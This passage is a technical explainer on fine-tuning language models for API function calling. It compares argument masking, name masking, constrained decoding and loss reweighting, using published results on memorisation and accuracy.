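| `"US"` | 0.20 | 1.609 | 1 | 0 |
| `, "include_adult": ` | 0.40 | 0.916 | 1 | 1 |
| `false` | 0.70 | 0.357 | 1 | 0 |
| `}}` | 0.98 | 0.020 | 1 | 1 |

The two losses are:

- ordinary: 5.374 / 12 = 0.448
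- masked: 3.079 / 8 = 0.385

The function name accounts for 10% of the ordinary loss and 17% of the masked loss, so masking makes training concentrate more on choosing the right function. The lower average loss doesn't mean that the masked model is better, because the two averages cover different tokens.

Masking the value stops training the model to write "US", but the parameter name `region` still counts toward the loss, so the model still learns to add a region to film searches and then has to find a value for it. Removing the parameter from the record, or adding the region to the request, would fix this.

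### Why the model can still fill in arguments

Argument masking changes the loss but not the text. The model still reads 1994 in the request and reads the description of `year` in the specification. It also has the correct value as input when it predicts the next part of the call.

An instruction-tuned model can usually copy a title or a number from its prompt before any training on API calls. LoRA keeps the original weights, and the masked loss doesn't directly train the model to fill in values differently, so after training the model can write `"year": ` and copy the number from the request much as it could before.

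Masking only works if the original model already copies values reliably, because masked training gives a weak model no practice at copying. It also doesn't teach special formats, such as a date order that the specification doesn't explain. The software should mask only the value itself, because if the closing quotation mark also has weight 0, training doesn't show the model where a text value ends.

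### How much masking helped in GOAT

Min and colleagues compared argument masking with ordinary LoRA tuning and with self-distillation. Ordinary tuning treats the recorded token as the only right answer. Self-distillation trains the model to match the probabilities that a pretrained model gives to the possible tokens, which keeps the tuned model closer to its earlier behaviour. If the pretrained model spreads its predictions for `region` over several countries, training pushes the tuned model less strongly towards "US".

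All three versions used Llama-3-8B with the trained retriever and planned the whole sequence at once. The last column divides invocation accuracy by selection accuracy:

| Tasks | Training | Selection accuracy | Invocation accuracy | Success rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across tools | LoRA | 44.0% | 19.2% | 12.0% | 0.44 |
| Across tools | LoRA with self-distillation | 45.5% | 18.5% | 11.5% | 0.41 |
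| Across tools | LoRA with argument masking | 59.4% | 26.5% | 12.3% | 0.45 |
| Within one tool | LoRA | 51.3% | 31.7% | 9.9% | 0.62 |
| Within one tool | LoRA with self-distillation | 52.8% | 33.0% | 13.8% | 0.63 |
| Within one tool | LoRA with argument masking | 69.1% | 33.8% | 16.5% | 0.49 |

Masking mostly improved how the model chose functions. If it had mainly stopped the model from repeating training values, a larger share of the functions the model chose should have come with the right arguments. The ratio is a rough measure of that share, and with masking it hardly changed across tools and fell within one tool.

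The ratio is rough because invocation accuracy penalises a wrong argument twice. If the model makes as many calls as the reference, the corrected ratio rises with masking from about 0.53 to 0.56 across tools and falls from about 0.71 to 0.62 within one tool, which doesn't change the conclusion. However, the extra functions that the masked model chose may have had arguments that were harder to fill in, such as an id from an earlier reply, and this could hide a real improvement in argument values.

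In this design the model names all the functions before it fills in any arguments, so a memorised year can't directly lead it to the wrong function. Masking may help because the function names make up more of the loss, or because the small LoRA addition no longer has to store values. Min and colleagues conclude that masking prevents memorisation and encourages the model to learn the structure of calls, but their results support the claim about structure better than the claim about memorisation.

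The effect on whole tasks is less certain. Across tools, masking raised the success rate by 0.3 points, which is about one task at most. Within one tool, masking raised it by 6.6 points, but self-distillation achieved more than half of that gain with almost no change in selection accuracy. Every figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, though the gains of 15 to 18 points in selection accuracy are probably too large for that. The comparison also covers only seen tasks, so it doesn't show whether masking helps with new APIs.

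### Which values a model memorises

*Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study from October 2026, suggests that models mainly memorise the values they can't find in the input. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues fine-tuned models on records containing invented codes. Researchers use such records, called canaries, to find out what a model has memorised.

In one experiment, the model had to classify a bank customer's message and repeat the customer's name and a four-digit reference code. The code was always part of the output and counted toward the loss. In some training runs the input contained the code, and in others "[redacted]" took its place.

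After training, the team hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability that the model gave them. If the correct code has rank *r*, its exposure is

exposure = log₂ 10,000 − log₂ *r*

The maximum is 13.29, for a code in first place. A code in the middle of the ranking, where half of all random guesses would do better, scores 1. A second experiment used screenshots and longer codes, with a maximum of 14.29. These are the median scores:

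| Experiment | Code visible in training | Code hidden in training |
|---|---|---|
| Bank messages, GPT-OSS-20B | Below 1.2 after 64 appearances | 13.29 by 16 appearances |
| Screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 after 4 appearances |

When the code was visible during training, the models learned to copy it and memorised almost nothing. To check this, the team put a different code in the input, and these models copied the new code in all of the bank messages and 91.2% of the screenshots.

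For inputs that contained the code in another form, such as binary, exposure was generally between the two extremes, although it came close to the maximum at high repetition. An API agent similarly converts a value from one form to another when it turns "last March" into a date.

In the film record, the model can copy the title, year and id. But the request gives no basis for writing `region "US"` or excluding adult films, so the model is more likely to memorise those values. In the worked example, once the model can copy 1994 with a probability of 0.9, that token adds only 0.105 to the loss, while "US" adds 1.609, so memorising "US" would lower the loss much more. The model is more likely to memorise the year when many training requests omit it or give it only indirectly.

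The comparison with argument masking isn't exact. Each canary code belonged to one record, while a value such as "US" can recur in hundreds of records, and the model can learn to use it habitually. Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the codes in the loss throughout, so they did not test masking.

Their other results show that counting repetitions isn't enough to predict what a model will memorise. In a small model trained at a constant learning rate, moving eight appearances of each code from the first fifth of training to the last raised median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. Rarely repeated codes also became easier to recover when the training data included other codes that appeared more often.

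### Masking the names instead

Name masking addresses a different problem. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) found in *Hammer* that models rely too much on function and parameter names. For example, a model may have learned in training that `timeout` takes a whole number of seconds. If a new API requires text such as "10s", the model may still write a whole number, even though the description explains the format.

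Their method replaces the names in the specifications with random strings. The film search might become:

```
Kq7TzB2m
Purpose:     search for films by title
Parameters:  x9LrPw     the title to look for (required)
             Bn4tVfe2   keep only films with this release year
```

The software makes the same replacements in the call that the model should write:

```
{"name": "Kq7TzB2m",
 "arguments": {"x9LrPw": "The Shawshank Redemption", "Bn4tVfe2": 1994}}
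```

The model can find the right function and parameters only by reading the descriptions. The method also replaces default values with random ones and adds these random values to the parameter descriptions, so the model has to read the defaults as well.

The value 1994 still counts towards the training loss. Name masking breaks the link between the word `year` and 1994, but the model could still learn to associate 1994 with the description "release year". The two kinds of masking complement each other, so an operator could use both.

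To test the effect, Lin and colleagues hid the names in Seal-Tools, a benchmark with 4,076 APIs, but kept descriptions that contained everything needed to make the calls. The accuracy of xLAM-1.3B, which was trained with ordinary names, dropped much more than that of their own Hammer-1.5B.

When the team trained a small Qwen2 model on Seal-Tools, masking a high share of the records slowed its progress on Seal-Tools but improved its results on API-Bank, a different benchmark. The conference version of the paper, *Robust Function-Calling for On-Device Language Models via Function Masking* (2025), recommends masking a third of the records in each pass through the data.

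The team also applied the whole method to the kind of base model behind xLAM-7B, using the same main dataset. The new model averaged an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 74.9 for complete calls, compared with 67.7 for xLAM-7B. Scores rose on three tests and fell by 4 to 6 points on the two parts of API-Bank. Name masking may not explain the whole difference, because the new model was also trained on 7,500 extra examples where no function was suitable.

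*ToolPRM* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison and finds a smaller gain from masking names, though it applies the masking to a second model, not to the calling model. This second model scores each part of a call as the calling model writes it, and the software drops low-scoring attempts early. On four groups of BFCL requests, the calling model averaged 82.8% alone, 84.9% with a scoring model trained on ordinary names, and 85.6% with one trained partly on masked names. Masking improved the results in all four groups, but by no more than one point.

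### Varying the values or restricting the output

Using more varied training values, as Greenstein and colleagues do, can also prevent the habit. Variety gives the model practice in copying unfamiliar values, which argument masking does not. But it helps less when the request never mentions the value. If the records contain 50 different regions that no user asked for, the model learns to pick a region at random.

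Software can also restrict what the model writes when it is in use, which requires no training. In *Octopus* (Chen, Li and Ma, 2024), the software multiplies the probability of each possible next token by 1 if the token is valid at that point and by 0 if it isn't:

next token = argmax [ *P*(token | text so far) × mask(token) ]

When the model is writing a function name, the software allows only tokens that continue the name of a real function, and when it is writing a number, only tokens that can form a number.

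Ruling out invalid tokens prevents badly formed calls, but it doesn't ensure that the values are right. Suppose a user asks for a film from 1972, and the model gives "The" a probability of 0.5 as the next token for `year`, 1994 a probability of 0.3 and 1972 a probability of 0.2. The software rules out "The", and the model writes 1994, which makes the call valid but wrong.

*ToolPRM* tests a related method that combines restricted output with a model for reranking the finished calls. On BFCL requests that need several different functions at once, this method raised the accuracy of the same small calling model from 80.0% to 82.5%, whereas the step-by-step scoring model raised it to 84.5%.

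### The case for giving calls more weight

Some researchers want training to concentrate more on the call, including its arguments. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BalanceSFT*, studied records in which the model reasons in writing before it makes a call. The reasoning averaged 351 tokens and the call 31, so the call accounted for only about 8% of the tokens in the loss. They average the loss separately for each part and combine the two averages:

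*L* = *α* *L*_reasoning + (1 − *α*) *L*_call

The weight *α* starts at 0.7 and changes during training, ending at 0.69 in the best run. The call's share of the weight therefore rises from 8% to 31%. These are the BFCL scores with this change alone:

| Model | Single-turn requests | Multi-turn requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7% → 82.2% | 38.3% → 41.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% → 76.8% | 33.3% → 34.6% |

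The final *α* was between 0.68 and 0.72 for every starting value from 0.5 to 0.9. This is surprising because the loss is linear in *α*, so minimising it would push *α* towards 0 or 1 unless the two averages were equal. An operator who wants to try the method could start with a fixed weight of 0.7.

*BalanceSFT* (Hao and colleagues) and GOAT (Min and colleagues) both give function names a larger share of the loss. *BalanceSFT* also gives argument values more weight, while GOAT gives them none. Their training data may explain why both approaches helped. *BalanceSFT* used 90,000 examples from about 3,800 APIs to teach general skills, while GOAT trains on a small catalogue and makes up many of the argument values. Neither paper tests giving the call more weight while masking its argument values.

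Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, offer a way to decide which tokens deserve more weight:

1. The software takes 1% of the training records and shuffles them, so that each request has an answer that belongs to another request.
2. It trains a copy of the model on the shuffled records.
3. It compares the copy's loss on each token with the original model's. If the loss has fallen, the token is predictable without the right request and counts as boilerplate. Otherwise it counts as specific to the record.
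4. In the main training, the group of tokens with the higher loss gets more weight. This is usually the specific group.

For Llama-3-8B, this raised the average score on four benchmarks from 52.5 to 59.3. Using fixed rules to pick out format tokens and fixed weights for the two groups lowered it to 44.5, so a crude division can make the model worse than it was at the start.

If nearly every record has `region "US"`, that value remains predictable after the shuffle and would probably count as boilerplate. A film title is specific to its record and would get more weight, which seems at first to contradict argument masking. But the shuffle test could help an operator find habitual values and mask only those. This also fits the canary results, in which the models copied visible values and memorised hidden ones.

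### When to mask and how to test it

Argument masking is worth trying when the catalogue is small, the training values are generated and the original model already copies well. It makes less sense when the model has to learn the value itself. For example, TMDB's "discover" endpoint can sort films by `popularity.desc`, and a model has to learn that "most popular first" means this option unless the specification lists the options clearly.

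| Kind of value | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the request | Title, year | Try with and without masking |
| Returned by an earlier call | Film id | Try with and without masking |
| Absent from the input | `region "US"` | Correct the record, or mask the value |
| Fixed code or listed option | `popularity.desc` | Keep in the loss |
| Converted from the request | "last March" as a date | Keep in the loss and vary the examples |

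The operator shouldn't rely on masking to protect real customer data. The final answer may repeat a masked name or order number, and the model is still trained on the answer's tokens. The operator should remove real customer data before training.

An operator can test masking as follows:

1. Train three versions on the same records: one with ordinary loss, one with every argument value masked, and one with only the habitual values masked. Repeat each with at least three random seeds.
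2. Write test requests that keep the call sequences but use new values. Make a second copy of each request that leaves out an optional value, and change the ids in the recorded replies.
3. Give the model the correct functions and ask it only to fill in the arguments. This separates argument errors from errors in choosing functions.
4. For each wrong value, check whether it is one of the most common training values for that parameter. If masking works as intended, these errors should become rarer.
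5. Score fixed codes, listed options and converted values separately, since masking is most likely to harm them.
6. Run the complete agent with its usual shortlist, on both familiar and new APIs, and compare selection accuracy, invocation accuracy and task success.
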